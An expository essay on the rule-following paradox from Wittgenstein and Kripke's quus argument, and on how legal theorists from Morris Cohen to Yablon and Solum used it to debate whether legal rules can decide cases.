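# The Rule-Following Paradox in Legal Theory and in Machine Generalization

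## The rule-following paradox from Wittgenstein to Kripke

The rule-following paradox is an argument in the philosophy of language that nothing in a person's past use of a rule settles what the rule requires in a new case. Ludwig Wittgenstein set it out in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke developed it into a full skeptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Legal theorists took it up within a few years, since courts also have to apply rules from old cases to new ones. A similar question arises when a machine-learning model trained on a finite set of examples receives an input unlike any of them.

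Both philosophers took their main examples from elementary arithmetic. If any rule determines its applications in advance, the rule for addition should, so a doubt that holds for addition probably also holds for "table", "green" or "reasonable care".

### The pupil who adds two

In section 185 of the *Investigations*, a teacher has taught a pupil to write out the natural numbers, and then other series in response to orders of the form "+n". Given "+2", the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and he has passed the teacher's exercises and tests up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, but the pupil does not see what is wrong. He points to the series and answers that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old explanations and examples does not help, because the pupil accepts all of them.

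Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands "+2" the way others would understand an order to add 2 as far as 1000, then 4 as far as 2000, then 6 as far as 3000, with the step growing by 2 after every further thousand. Both rules give the same 500 steps from 0 to 1000, but the next number is 1002 on the teacher's rule and 1004 on the pupil's. A rule's extension is the set of answers it gives across all cases, including those nobody has yet encountered. These two rules have different extensions, even though they give the same answers to every exercise the teacher set.

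The teacher will want to say that he meant 1002 to come after 1000. But he would have to say the same of 1868 after 1866 and 100036 after 100034, and he cannot have thought of each of these steps. He may reply that he meant the pupil to write the next number but one every time, and that all the steps follow from this. But the pupil can agree to that sentence too, and their dispute is about what follows from it at a given stage. Wittgenstein accepts that if someone had asked the teacher at the time which number comes after 1000, he would have replied "1002". He rejects the further idea that when the teacher meant the order, his mind flew ahead and took every step in advance.

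### Kripke's skeptic

Kripke moved the difficulty from a strange pupil to an ordinary competent adult. Suppose that Jones has never added numbers as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, having done only finitely many sums, and 57 merely stands in for it.) Jones now meets the problem 68 + 57 and answers 125. A "bizarre skeptic" asks why he is so confident. Perhaps, she suggests, Jones has always used "plus" and "+" for a different function, which Kripke called quus:

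x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57  
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every answer Jones has ever given is correct whether he meant addition or quus. If he meant quus and wants to keep using the word as he always has, he should now answer 5.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two senses in which "125" might be correct. In the arithmetical sense, 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and the skeptic agrees that it is. Her doubt is metalinguistic and concerns which function Jones's word "plus" stood for. Jones cannot answer that he once told himself to say 125 in this case, because he had never considered it. He will say instead that he is applying the same function as before. Kripke replies, in a line Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, "who is to say what function this was?"

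Kripke admitted that the suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and the skeptic asks Jones to produce that fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke put two conditions on an answer. The fact must constitute Jones's meaning plus rather than quus. It must also show why he is justified in answering 125 and is not just guessing.

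The skeptic lets Jones cite any kind of fact about his behavior or inner life, and she grants him a perfect memory and full access to his own mind. She starts by asking only about the past because she needs words to have a meaning now to state her question. Once she has shown that no fact settled what Jones meant last year, she can repeat the argument for what he means today.

The argument also applies to words outside arithmetic. Kripke imagined a speaker who sees a table at the base of the Eiffel Tower for the first time. Perhaps this speaker always used "table" to mean *tabair*, which applies to any table not found at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair found there.

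### The candidate answers

Jones has solved hundreds of problems, and each answer was both the sum and the quus of the two numbers, so his record fits both functions equally well. A longer record would not help, because the skeptic can choose a function that diverges from addition at larger numbers. If Jones has worked with numbers up to a million, she will define a function that agrees with addition up to a million and gives 5 beyond it.

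Jones has a better reply. He learned addition as a general method, as everyone does, rather than as a list of answers. To add 68 and 57, he can count out 68 marbles, count out another 57, push the heaps together and count them all. But the skeptic can treat "count" as she treated "plus". Perhaps by "count" Jones meant an operation that matches ordinary counting except when a heap was made by joining two others, one of which holds 57 marbles or more, in which case the result is 5. If Jones explains "count" by a further rule about pairing marbles with numerals, she can ask what he meant by "pairing". In this regress of interpretations, each rule for applying a rule needs another rule for its own application. Wittgenstein had made the point in section 198 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, writing that "every interpretation hangs in the air together with what it interprets" and cannot support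 it.

Many philosophers have preferred a reply that appeals to dispositions instead of instructions. A disposition is what a person would answer if asked. Jones never met 68 + 57 until today, but he would have said 125 if someone had asked him last year. On the dispositional view, his having meant plus consists only in being disposed to answer this way. This view improves on an appeal to his past answers, because dispositions extend to problems that never came up. Kripke nevertheless raised three objections to it.

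The simplest objection is that dispositions, too, are finite. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before he finished reading them, so he has no disposition to give the sum of two such numbers. The skeptic can therefore redefine quus so that it agrees with addition for every pair of numbers small enough for Jones to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for all other pairs. Every answer Jones would give then fits both addition and quus.

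People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose that Jones regularly forgets to carry, so he would answer 115 to 68 + 57. Most people would say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, then 115 is the right answer for him, and he is correctly computing some other function. A defender of the dispositional view may try to exclude such errors by asking what Jones would answer in ideal conditions, with unlimited time and memory and no slips. Kripke rejected this repair as circular, because 115 counts as a slip only if Jones meant to add, and his dispositions were supposed to explain what he meant.

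Kripke's remaining objection was that a disposition is a fact about what Jones would say, while what Jones meant bears on what he ought to say. Kripke called the relation of meaning to future action "normative, not descriptive". This is the most contested of his three objections. Nearly everyone accepts that a meaningful word applies correctly to some things and incorrectly to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss among the critics of the stronger view that meaning itself places obligations on speakers. A reader persuaded by these critics can discount this objection, but the objections from finitude and error would still stand, because both concern which function the dispositions pick out.

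The dispositional view still has able defenders. Claudine Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes a reply by the philosopher Henry Jackman. On the view that Kripke attacked, the meaning of each word depends on one particular disposition. Jackman would look at a speaker's use of language as a whole and assign the meanings that make the best sense of all of it together. Jones's trouble with carrying can then count as an error, for example because he accepts correction when a shop assistant points it out. Jackman believes that the same approach also answers the objection from finitude, which he regards as Kripke's most serious. That is harder to see. The whole body of a speaker's dispositions is finite as well, and the skeptic can look for a strange function that fits all of it. (Kripke rejected a related proposal too, that Jones might embody addition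 as a calculating machine does.)

Jones may object that he doesn't need a theory of his own behavior, because he knows from the inside what he meant. Perhaps meaning plus has its own feel, as a headache does. But even if a distinctive feeling has accompanied every addition he has done, a feeling is not an instruction, and it would not select 125 over 5 when he adds new numbers. A mental image would not settle the answer either, since Jones could apply it in more than one way. Wittgenstein anticipated this argument in section 160 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where he imagines a fluent reader who, perhaps because of a drug, reads out an unfamiliar text with the sensation of reciting something learned by heart. Wittgenstein asks whether the man is therefore not really reading, and he plainly expects the answer no.

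A more austere version of the same reply holds that meaning plus is a state of its own kind, which no one can explain in terms of feelings, images or dispositions. Kripke thought this left unexplained the main mystery of how a state of a finite mind could already contain the answers to infinitely many additions. Appealing to abstract objects does not remove the mystery. Even if the word "plus" has a timeless sense, as the logician Gottlob Frege held, some fact about Jones would still have to determine that he has grasped that sense rather than the sense of "quus".

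Kripke argues by elimination, so his argument depends on whether his list of candidates for what constitutes meaning is complete and whether his reasons for rejecting each one are sound. Philosophers still defend two of the candidates he rejected, dispositions and irreducible states of meaning. His case against dispositions is more developed, because it shows in detail how they fail to rule out a rival function. His objection to irreducible states is mainly that they explain nothing, and a philosopher who doubts that meaning can be explained in other terms may accept that.

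### Evidence for a rule and the fact of having one

Someone who asks "How do you know which rule you meant?" is asking for evidence, while someone who asks "What makes it so that you meant that rule?" is asking for the fact itself, whether or not anyone has evidence of it. The two questions are easy to confuse, and much in the later debates depends on distinguishing them.

Underdetermination is the condition in which the available evidence fits several rules, whether or not some further fact picks one out. Before the pupil reached 1000, the exercises fitted two rules, so the teacher could not tell which one the pupil had learned. Kripke's skeptic makes a much stronger claim, that no fact makes it true that Jones meant plus. She concludes this because Jones cannot identify such a fact even when given all the evidence there could be, including complete knowledge of his own past and mind.

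Jones may reply that addition is a simpler hypothesis than quus, which has an odd exception built into it. Scientists often choose between theories on such grounds, and simplicity is a respectable answer to "how do you know?" Kripke set it aside because simplicity helps in choosing between hypotheses about some fact, and the skeptic wants to know what the fact is.

James Shaw, whose work Verheggen also describes, gives a related idea a larger explanatory role. On his account, addition is the most regular continuation of the sums that Jones and other people have actually done, and this regularity partly constitutes their meaning addition. This offers an answer to "what makes it so?", but it depends on the ordinary notion of regularity. The pupil in section 185 also believed that he was going on in the same way, so Shaw needs a reason why the ordinary notion counts rather than the pupil's.

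Philosophers disagree about which of the two questions drives Kripke's argument. Alexander Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, defends the standard reading, on which the argument concerns facts throughout and the talk of what Jones can know is a dramatic device. Hannah Ginsborg thinks knowledge is essential to the argument. On her view, someone who does not know that he should write 1002 after 1000 does not understand "+2". Similarly, if Jones does not know that 125 is the correct way to go on from his earlier uses of "plus", he does not understand the word and so means nothing by it. Her solution is that people can know how to go on from earlier uses without first knowing what they meant by them. Miller does not think this works. On both readings, the skeptic reaches a conclusion about what facts there are, not just about what evidence Jones has.

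### The skeptical solution

If every candidate fails, it seems to follow that nobody has ever meant anything by any word. Kripke called this result "insane and intolerable". It also undermines itself, since a person who accepted it could not mean anything by saying so. George Wilson distinguishes two skeptical conclusions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The basic conclusion is that no facts about a speaker, of the sort the skeptic demands, constitute her meaning something by a word. The radical conclusion is that no one means anything by any word. Wittgenstein, as Kripke read him, accepts the basic conclusion but rejects the radical one, so he has to explain how people can mean something by their words without such facts.

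Kripke modeled his skeptical solution on the work of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Hume argued that nobody observes a necessary connection between a cause and its effect, then explained why people may still talk of causes. A straight solution to the problem about meaning would identify a fact that makes it true that someone follows a rule. Kripke's skeptical solution concedes that there is no such fact and explains when a community may still say that someone follows a rule.

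In his sceptical solution, Kripke asked when people may assert the sentence "Jones means addition by 'plus'" and what use they have for asserting it, rather than what would make it true. They may assert it when Jones's answers agree with their own in enough cases. A teacher will say that a child can add once the child has got enough sums right, and will take it back if the child starts answering 5 to problems like 68 + 57. Such judgments are useful. For example, a grocer who judges that a customer can add expects them both to arrive at the same bill. The judgments are supported by a shared practice, in which members of a group have been trained to apply a rule and correct mistakes in largely the same way.

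One consequence is that there can be no private language. If no one else's practice bears on what a person does, nothing separates following a rule from merely thinking one is following it. Wittgenstein drew this conclusion in section 202 of the *Investigations*, which is where Kripke thought the argument against private language really ends.

Kripke's skeptical solution explains why people call the pupil's 1004 a mistake and why they would be right to stop relying on his arithmetic. But it provides no fact, beyond their agreement with each other, that makes them right about the rule and the pupil wrong. Kripke accepted this limitation by not claiming that 125 is correct *because* most people would answer 125. That claim would be a straight solution with the community's dispositions in place of Jones's, and it would face the same objections, because a community's dispositions are finite and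 a whole community can make the same mistake.

### Section 201 and Kripke's reading

Kripke found his paradox in the first paragraph of section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein states "our paradox" there: "no course of action could be determined by a rule", since people can always find a reading of the rule on which what they did agrees with it. He adds that, if so, every course of action can also be brought into conflict with the rule, so "there would be neither accord nor conflict here".

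In the second paragraph, Wittgenstein says that this reasoning contains a misunderstanding. He finds evidence of it in the way "we place one interpretation behind another", each satisfying us for a moment, until we think of yet another behind it. He says this reveals "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". This grasp shows from case to case in what people call following the rule and going against it. Wittgenstein would use "interpretation" only for substituting one expression of a rule for another. In that sense, Jones interprets the rule when he explains "add" by means of "count", but not when he simply writes down 125.

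In section 198, Wittgenstein writes that a traveller follows a signpost because he has been trained to react to it in a certain way, and only insofar as signposts have an established use, a custom. In section 202, he writes that following a rule is a practice.

Most Wittgenstein scholars have concluded that Kripke misread him. According to Verheggen, early responses to Kripke's book almost unanimously rejected its interpretation. Commentators accused Kripke of neglecting the lines right after the paradox. They held that Wittgenstein never accepted the paradox, and so needed no skeptical solution to it, but wanted to dissolve it by exposing the mistaken assumption on which it rests. Legal theorists later cited the same lines against colleagues who had used the paradox to attack legal rules. Kripke himself had presented the argument as one that struck him in reading Wittgenstein and, as Miller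 notes, endorsed neither the argument nor its solution.

Philosophers soon began to judge the argument separately from the question of whose it was, and many thought they could not simply dismiss it. This seems right, because a poor reading of Wittgenstein may still be a good argument. Section 201 offers a way to stop the regress, since a person who can grasp a rule without interpreting it needs no further rule to apply it. But Kripke's skeptic can still ask what makes the rule Jones grasps in this way plus and not quus. Those who want to dissolve the paradox will say that training and custom are a sufficient answer and that demanding a further fact repeats the original mistake, while philosophers who take Kripke's problem seriously think the demand is fair.

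### Legal indeterminacy

Lawyers have a related worry about legal indeterminacy, the claim that the legal rules and the facts of a case do not together yield one outcome. A theorist can make this claim about a few hard cases or about every case. Because the claim concerns the legal rules as a whole, a gap in one statute is not enough to establish it. Another statute or an earlier decision may fill the gap.

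Vagueness is a narrower problem than the rule-following paradox. If a town forbids loud music at night, the ban clearly covers three in the morning and not noon, but competent English speakers could describe some moments around dusk either way. This kind of vagueness affects particular words in borderline cases. It leads to legal indeterminacy if no other rule deals with dusk, and the town council can remove most of it by writing "after 10 p.m." instead. The quus argument does not depend on borderline cases, since "plus" is not a vague word and 68 + 57 is a clear example of addition. If the argument succeeds there, it also applies to music at three in the morning, and putting a clock time in the ordinance will not help.

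A clearly worded rule can also leave the outcome open. In section 189 Wittgenstein contrasts the formula y = x², which fixes a value of y for each value of x, with y ≠ x², which does not. A statute that allows a judge to impose any fine up to 500 dollars resembles the second formula. The statute's wording is enough to explain why the rules and the facts do not yield one outcome, without any appeal to the paradox.

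Unpredictability, finally, is the inability of observers to foretell a judge's decision, and it can occur without legal indeterminacy, or the reverse. The tax code may yield exactly one figure for an estate while nobody can guess what a careless or corrupt judge will award. Every lawyer in town may also know that the local judge finds for landlords, even on a point of tenancy that the law leaves wide open. Predicting a judge's decisions means knowing the judge's dispositions, and Kripke's argument against dispositions applies to judges as much as to Jones. A theorist who cites the steady record of the courts as proof that legal rules decide cases must therefore still show that the record reflects what the rules require, and not just what judges tend to do.

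## How legal theorists came to argue that rules cannot decide cases, 1933 to 1987

Legal theorists doubted that past decisions can fix a rule long before Kripke published his argument. In *Law and the Social Order* (1933), the American philosopher Morris Raphael Cohen objected to the way lawyers spoke of the *ratio decidendi*, the rule on which a court rests its decision, as if a single case could establish it. He wrote that a single case falls under "any number of rules of varying generality", so it cannot establish any of them. Suppose that a court orders a man to pay for sheep that his dog has killed. The decision fits both a rule about dogs and a rule about all domestic animals, but only the second rule would make him pay if his cat killed a neighbor's hens.

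Cohen compared decisions to points and rules to lines, and any number of lines pass through one point. He still thought that judges decide cases by rules, and Charles Yablon, in *Law and Metaphysics* (1987), describes him as an opponent of those lawyers who denied that rules exist outside the mind. Cohen held that each decision, because of its relation to earlier ones, "tends to fix the immediate direction of the stream of legal decision". Two points fix a straight line, but any number of curves pass through two points, or through two thousand. Cohen's remedy was to look at more cases, and Kripke's skeptic would raise the same objection to it that she raised to Jones's longer record of sums.

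His son Felix had already gone further. Felix Cohen was one of the legal realists, American lawyers of the 1920s and 1930s who held that rules do much less to decide cases than judges claim. In a 1931 article quoted in Solum's *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (1987), he wrote that every judicial decision is a choice between rules that "logically fit all past decisions" but give conflicting results in the case at hand. The claim applies however many decisions the courts have already made.

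The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a different doubt, a legal version of the regress of interpretations, in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Courts use canons of interpretation to read unclear statutes. Under one canon, judges read general words at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the items listed. If a statute taxes "cars, trucks, motorcycles and other vehicles", a judge can use the canon to exclude a rowing boat. The canon helps less with an electric bicycle, because the judge still has to decide what "the same kind" means. Hart remarked that canons can reduce such uncertainty but cannot remove it, since they are themselves general rules whose words need interpretation.

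Hart, like Morris Cohen, was not a skeptic. He acknowledged a debt to Wittgenstein, but he thought rules fail to decide cases only at their edges. In 1958 he had written that general words must have "a core of settled meaning" as well as a penumbra of debatable cases, or people could not communicate. An ordinary car driven into a park falls within the core of a ban on vehicles in the park. The theorists of the 1980s denied that this core gives judges any more guidance than the edges do.

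### The critical legal scholars

Many of these theorists belonged to critical legal studies, a movement of left-wing American law professors who held that legal reasoning conceals political choices. They already knew how to argue that a particular rule did not settle a case. Solum takes one of his examples from Duncan Kennedy, a leading member of the movement. In contract law, an agreement that increases one party's obligations and gives that party nothing in return is unenforceable. But a judge who wants to enforce it can find that the parties implicitly cancelled their old contract and made a new one on the harsher terms.

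Such demonstrations cover only one doctrine at a time, so an opponent can always point to a rule that nobody has yet shown to be indeterminate. To claim that no legal rule ever decides a case, the critical scholars needed an argument that applied to even the clearest rule, and some of them thought they had found one in Wittgenstein.

Mark Tushnet was among the earliest legal theorists to cite Wittgenstein on rules. In 1981 he called Wittgenstein his "fancy citation" for the view that the legal realists' problems came from the concept of a rule and the nature of language. In *Following the Rules Laid Down*, Tushnet (1983) attacked two theories about how American judges should read the Constitution. Interpretivists told judges to follow the framers' intentions, while defenders of neutral principles told them to decide by general principles that they were prepared to apply in all similar cases.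 Both groups hoped to stop judges from imposing their own preferences.

Tushnet took an example about continuing a series of numbers from Wittgenstein, by way of the British philosopher Peter Winch, and applied it to judges. The example bears on neutral principles because the pupil who wrote 1004 after 1000 also thought he was being consistent, so telling him to treat similar cases alike would not have changed his answer. Tushnet did not think a judge could solve this problem by looking up the principle an earlier court had stated, because many principles make sense of any earlier decision. He wrote that introductory law courses teach students that the principles offered in judicial opinions are "never good enough".

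Tushnet did not think that judges therefore decide at random. They could rule that the Constitution requires socialism, he argued, but their socialization keeps them from doing so. Neutral principles would constrain judges only if people already shared an understanding of how judges should reason. If they did, he concluded, they would not need a constitutional theory to hold judges in check.

Joseph Singer reached a similar conclusion in *The Player and the Cards* (1984) without relying on Wittgenstein. Langille (1988) notes in *Revolution Without Foundation* that Singer drew instead on the American pragmatist Richard Rorty. Singer defines a body of legal rules as determinate only if it is comprehensive, consistent, directive and self-revising. This standard is so demanding that a single gap would make a whole code indeterminate, even if the code still ruled out nearly every result a judge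 might imagine.

Singer thought the matter was urgent because the ideal of the rule of law depends on judges appearing to apply the law rather than make it. They can appear to do so only if rules determine their decisions. Like Tushnet, he accepted that decisions may still be predictable. An observer who knows the court, the community's customs and the judge's ideology can often predict the result, even though the arguments in the judge's opinion do not determine it.

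*Politics of Reason* (James Boyle, 1985) traced the argument's history. The formalists, the older lawyers whom the realists attacked, had worried that moral values might be merely subjective, in which case a judge who relied on values would be imposing her own. They therefore turned to the essential meaning of words, which they thought a judge could discover without consulting her values. Boyle thought that the realists and Wittgenstein had shown that words have no such essence, so judges could not rely on that either. He acknowledged that Wittgenstein himself did not seem to share the interpretation he was drawing on.

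Yablon (1985), in *The Indeterminacy of the Law*, tried to work out what the critical scholars could mean when they called law indeterminate. He began with practicing lawyers, who believe both that they can find authorities for either side of any dispute and that the predictions they sell to clients are often right. Yablon thought a single case could be both open to argument and predictable, whereas most scholars reconciled the two beliefs by supposing that easy cases are predictable and hard cases are not. A lawyer can construct an argument that makes perfect sense within existing doctrine and be virtually certain that no judge will accept it. One of Yablon's examples was Singer's argument that the Fourteenth Amendment requires socialism.

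Yablon took the critical claim to be that doctrine may predict what judges will do but can never adequately explain why they did it. To show how this is possible, he compared doctrine to rainfall. If total rainfall in the United States varies little from year to year, the 1984 figure will predict the 1985 figure, but the rain in 1984 does not cause the rain in 1985. Doctrine consists largely of what judges did in earlier disputes, and later disputes tend to be decided by the same judges or people like them, so it would be surprising if doctrine did not help lawyers predict decisions. To forecast a federal trial judge's decision, Yablon would look first at that judge's own recent decisions and perhaps fourth at the Supreme Court's, although Supreme Court decisions have the highest legal authority.

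### From words to judges

Ahilan Arulanantham, in *Breaking the Rules?* (1998), and Langille both reconstructed the argument that runs through this literature. Set out in full, it goes as follows:

1. Nothing in the past use of a word, or in the mind of the person who used it, settles how the word applies to a new case.
2. Explaining the word by means of other words does not help, because the same is true of them.
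3. Legislators and judges state legal rules in words.
4. So a legal rule and the facts of a new case do not together settle the outcome.
5. Judges do reach outcomes, so something else must lead them there, such as their politics or their training.
6. The rule of law requires that legal rules settle what judges decide.
7. So no court can provide the rule of law.

Steps 1 and 2 are the rule-following paradox, and step 4 is legal indeterminacy in its most general form. Tushnet and Boyle move from claims about language to claims about judges in the first five steps. Singer reached step 4 by a different argument and gave the clearest statement of step 6. But he believed that legal practice could be justified on grounds other than the determinacy of its rules, so he took the argument as a reason to give up the ideal of determinate rules, not to abolish the courts.

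Step 5 is open to doubt. If a statute cannot settle a new case because its words always need interpretation, it is unclear how a judge's politics could. A conservative judge has to work out what conservatism requires in a dispute over software patents, and nothing in her earlier opinions settles that either. Arulanantham answers on the skeptics' behalf, suggesting that a judge has to interpret a legal rule before she applies it, but that her social beliefs work at a level of understanding more basic than interpretation.

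This answer concedes a lot, because if upbringing can lead a judge to a decision without any act of interpretation, legal training might do the same. A trained judge might simply see that a properly signed will is valid. Solum adds that many judges report that legal rules constrain their decisions, and that the natural explanation is that they look at the rules and choose within the limits they see there. A skeptic who thinks the rules do nothing has to explain these reports in some other way, and also show how social forces produce the decision without working through the judge's understanding of the law.

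### The murderer's inheritance

Arulanantham illustrates the argument with the rule that two signatures make a valid will. An alternative rule is that two signatures make a valid will unless the heir killed the person who made it. Suppose a state's courts have ruled on a thousand wills, upholding every will with two signatures and rejecting the rest. If none of the heirs had killed anyone, all thousand decisions are correct under both rules.

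A murderer now comes to court with his victim's will, which has two signatures. He inherits under the plain rule but not under the rule with the exception. If the judge announces that she will apply the same rule as her predecessors, the parties still do not know which of the two rules she means. She cannot find the answer in what the legislators had in mind if none of them ever thought about murderers. The skeptic can also produce stranger rules. Arulanantham suggests one under which a will needs a third signature once people can sign electronically.

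New York's highest court decided a case of this kind, Riggs v. Palmer, in 1889. A man had murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the grandfather's will. The court conceded that the statutes on wills, "if literally construed", gave the property to the murderer. Over Judge Gray's dissent, it refused to let him inherit, on the principle that no one may profit from his own wrong.

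Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, made the case famous in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), where he used it to distinguish legal rules from legal principles. Arulanantham explains how a skeptic could draw a different lesson from it. The skeptic would argue that if these judges could find a way around a statute that looked perfectly clear, other judges can do the same elsewhere, because a lawyer can find some principle to support any result.

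Riggs supports the skeptic less than this suggests. The judges knew what the plain rule required, as their concession about the literal reading shows. They disagreed about whether a principle should override it. Such a conflict could arise even if every legal rule had a fixed extension, just as a person can know what a promise requires and still wonder whether to keep it. The pupil in section 185, by contrast, does not see that writing 1004 departs from the rule. The court also gave an understandable reason for its exception, whereas nobody has a reason to make an exception to addition at 57.

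A skeptic may fairly answer that the "literal" reading is only one more interpretation, so the paradox applies to it too. But this objection depends entirely on the paradox, and it would apply equally to a will that leaves everything to a blameless niece.

Ordinary legal argument cannot stretch a rule that far. Solum discusses an attempt by Girardeau Spann, another critical scholar, to unsettle the constitutional requirement that a president be at least thirty-five. Spann argued that the requirement might stand for the principle that only mature people should be president, in which case a court might admit a precocious candidate of thirty-four. Solum replies that this principle would still exclude an immature child of eleven. Even on Spann's reading, the rule excludes most people under thirty-five, and only someone who relies on the paradox can say that it does not exclude the child.

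### Two kinds of indeterminacy

Yablon returned to the subject in 1987, when he reviewed Kripke's book for an audience of lawyers. He thought that in much of the debate, theorists had confused two ways a rule can fail to settle a case. He called one Kripkean indeterminacy, which means that no fact justifies one application of the rule over another. If Kripke's skeptic is right, every rule that people can put into words is indeterminate in this sense, including the rules of addition.

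A rule is causally indeterminate, by contrast, when it fails to lead competent people to the same answer. This affects only some rules, and it depends on who is applying them and where. Yablon's example is the instruction "Dress appropriately". Guests at a traditional funeral may all understand it the same way, while guests at an office party may have no idea what to wear, so the same instruction can be causally indeterminate at the party but not at the funeral.

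He explained the difference with a series of numbers. If someone writes 2, 4 and asks for the next number, 6 is a sensible answer, because the rule may be to add 2, but so is 8, because the rule may be to double. If the series runs 2, 4, 6, 8, the additional numbers remove the causal indeterminacy. Nearly everyone answers 10, and people are so confident of this that they put such questions in tests of mathematical aptitude.

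The added numbers do not reduce Kripkean indeterminacy. The longer series also fits a rule that adds 2 at each step up to 8 and then adds 151, which gives 159. No fact about the four numbers makes 10 the right continuation rather than 159. Yablon concluded that the two answers are equally appropriate in the Kripkean sense, and that the longer series is exactly as indeterminate as the shorter one.

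Yablon used the distinction to settle a dispute between Dworkin and Stanley Fish, a literary theorist who also wrote about law. In 1982 Dworkin had compared judges to writers who take turns continuing the same story. He argued that a writer who joins late has less freedom than the one who began, because she has to fit everything already written, and that a judge who inherits many precedents likewise has less freedom than one who inherits few. Fish argued that every writer in the chain is equally free, because later writers may disagree about whether the story so far is satire or realism, and they cannot settle the matter by appealing to a text they read differently.

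According to Yablon, each was right about a different kind of indeterminacy. Judges' decisions do become more predictable where there is a great deal of case law, just as people's answers converge once the series reaches 8. Dworkin was therefore right about causal indeterminacy. But no amount of case law can justify the next decision in the Kripkean sense, and Fish was right about that. (Yablon admitted that Fish's position was less clear than Dworkin's, because Fish also held that all the authors are equally constrained by their understanding of their own role.)

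This explains why the two men could disagree so completely about the same line of cases, but it does not quite settle the dispute. Yablon acknowledged in a footnote that Dworkin wanted to say how judges *should* choose among the rules that fit a chain of precedent, and judges' agreement on an answer does not show that it is the right one. Yablon's comparison with rainfall raises a further difficulty. By "constrained" he meant here that judges become more predictable, and in 1985 he had argued that a record may predict decisions without causing them. Dworkin's account would lead one to expect predictable decisions in a crowded field of law, but judges who share a background might produce the same pattern.

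### Original intent and neutral principles

The skeptical argument does succeed against some claims lawyers have made. In the 1970s and 1980s, defenders of original intent held that judges must interpret a law by its authors' intentions, because every other method leaves the judge free to choose. Yablon thought that Kripke had refuted this argument. Even with the perfect memory that the skeptic grants him, Jones cannot find a fact that settles what he meant. A judge knows far less about what the framers of the Constitution meant, since there were many of them and they are dead. If a person's fully known intentions do not determine how his own rule applies to a new case, then the partly known intentions of other people do not either.

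Evidence of intent can still be useful despite this objection. If the legislature's minutes recorded a discussion of murderous heirs, and everyone present wanted to bar them from inheriting, a judge who read the minutes in a case like Riggs would have little doubt about how to rule. Other judges would probably agree with her. The minutes would reduce causal indeterminacy, which is all that a modest defender of original intent needs. Yablon's objection applies to the stronger view that intent fixes every application of a law and that nothing else can.

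A defender could also recast the view as a claim about language, that people may say they know what a rule means only when they know directly what its author intended. Yablon granted that the paradox does not refute this claim, but he found it implausible as an account of how people talk. He was surely right, since drivers say they know what a stop sign means without knowing who drafted the traffic code.

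Defenders of neutral principles often describe them as attitudes that a good judge brings to new cases, such as impartiality and respect for precedent. Yablon compared this with the reply that Jones meant plus because he was disposed to answer 125. To show what is wrong with that reply, he took Kripke's example of 57 * 68, in which the asterisk has no meaning, and answered 12. Something in his background presumably disposed him to say 12, but that does not make 12 correct, because the problem has no correct answer.

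A judge's impartial habits may explain her decision without showing that it was the correct response to a rule that existed before the case. But the paradox gives no reason to stop valuing impartial judges. As Yablon added, a society may value them for their own sake, whether or not their impartiality leads them to correct results.

### Arithmetic and the legitimacy of law

The paradox applies to arithmetic at least as well as to law. Schoolteachers mark 57 + 68 = 5 as a mistake, and nobody thinks they are imposing their politics on their pupils. If a practice were illegitimate whenever its rules were indeterminate in Kripke's sense, arithmetic, chess and every other activity with rules would be illegitimate too. This is absurd, so step 7 does not follow from the paradox. Step 6 is plausible only if "settle" means that the rules lead competent judges to the same answer, but step 4 establishes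 only that no fact justifies the answer they give.

Yablon raised this objection himself, writing that Kripke's argument gives little support to those who think legal rules are illegitimate because they are indeterminate. He also accepted Kripke's skeptical solution, which bases judgments about whether someone is following a rule on a community's agreement. He denied that someone who moves a rook diagonally is following the rules of chess, or that a city with segregated schools is complying with the Fourteenth Amendment, and he did not think the paradox gave him any reason to hesitate.

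Solum makes the same complaint using an example from traffic law. A driver goes through a red light on a Tuesday in a blue Mercedes. It is logically possible that the words "motor vehicle" have never covered blue Mercedes on Tuesdays, and no definition of "motor vehicle" can exclude every such possibility. But no judge will decide a case differently after thinking about this, just as no one lives differently after reflecting that she might be a brain in a vat. Hard cases do affect how people act. A company that cannot tell how a court will read a tax statute, for example, has to plan for more than one result. Solum thinks the skeptics' argument lost its critical force when they extended it to every case.

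A skeptic can reply that arithmetic is a poor comparison because courts have power over people. A court can take away someone's house, which a teacher correcting a sum cannot do. Arulanantham explains that this power matters in a democracy because people who lose in court are supposed to be able to accept the result, having had some say, through their votes, in the rules that decided the case. If the judge's ideology decided it instead, the loser had no say in what decided the case.

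This is a serious worry about judges, but the paradox does little to support it. The worry is justified where competent judges would decide the same case differently depending on their politics. How often that happens is a question about causal indeterminacy, which researchers can study court by court. A conservative judge and a radical one would give the same answer in the case of the blameless niece and the properly signed will. The losing relatives may dislike the statute, but they have no special reason to think they lost because of the judge's ideology. Tushnet could reply that judges agree about the niece only because of their training, but the same is true of people who agree about 68 + 57.

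Yablon held in 1985 that doctrine never adequately explains a decision, but his 1987 review contains one of the clearest statements of why the paradox cannot discredit law. His 1985 view gives some support to Arulanantham, who counts him with Tushnet and Boyle among the theorists who think law radically indeterminate, and to Solum, who lists him with the strong skeptics. But the passage Solum quotes from the 1985 article, on how an advocate can find authorities for any position a client wishes to take, describes what litigators believe. Yablon went straight on to contrast that belief with their equally familiar ability to predict results.

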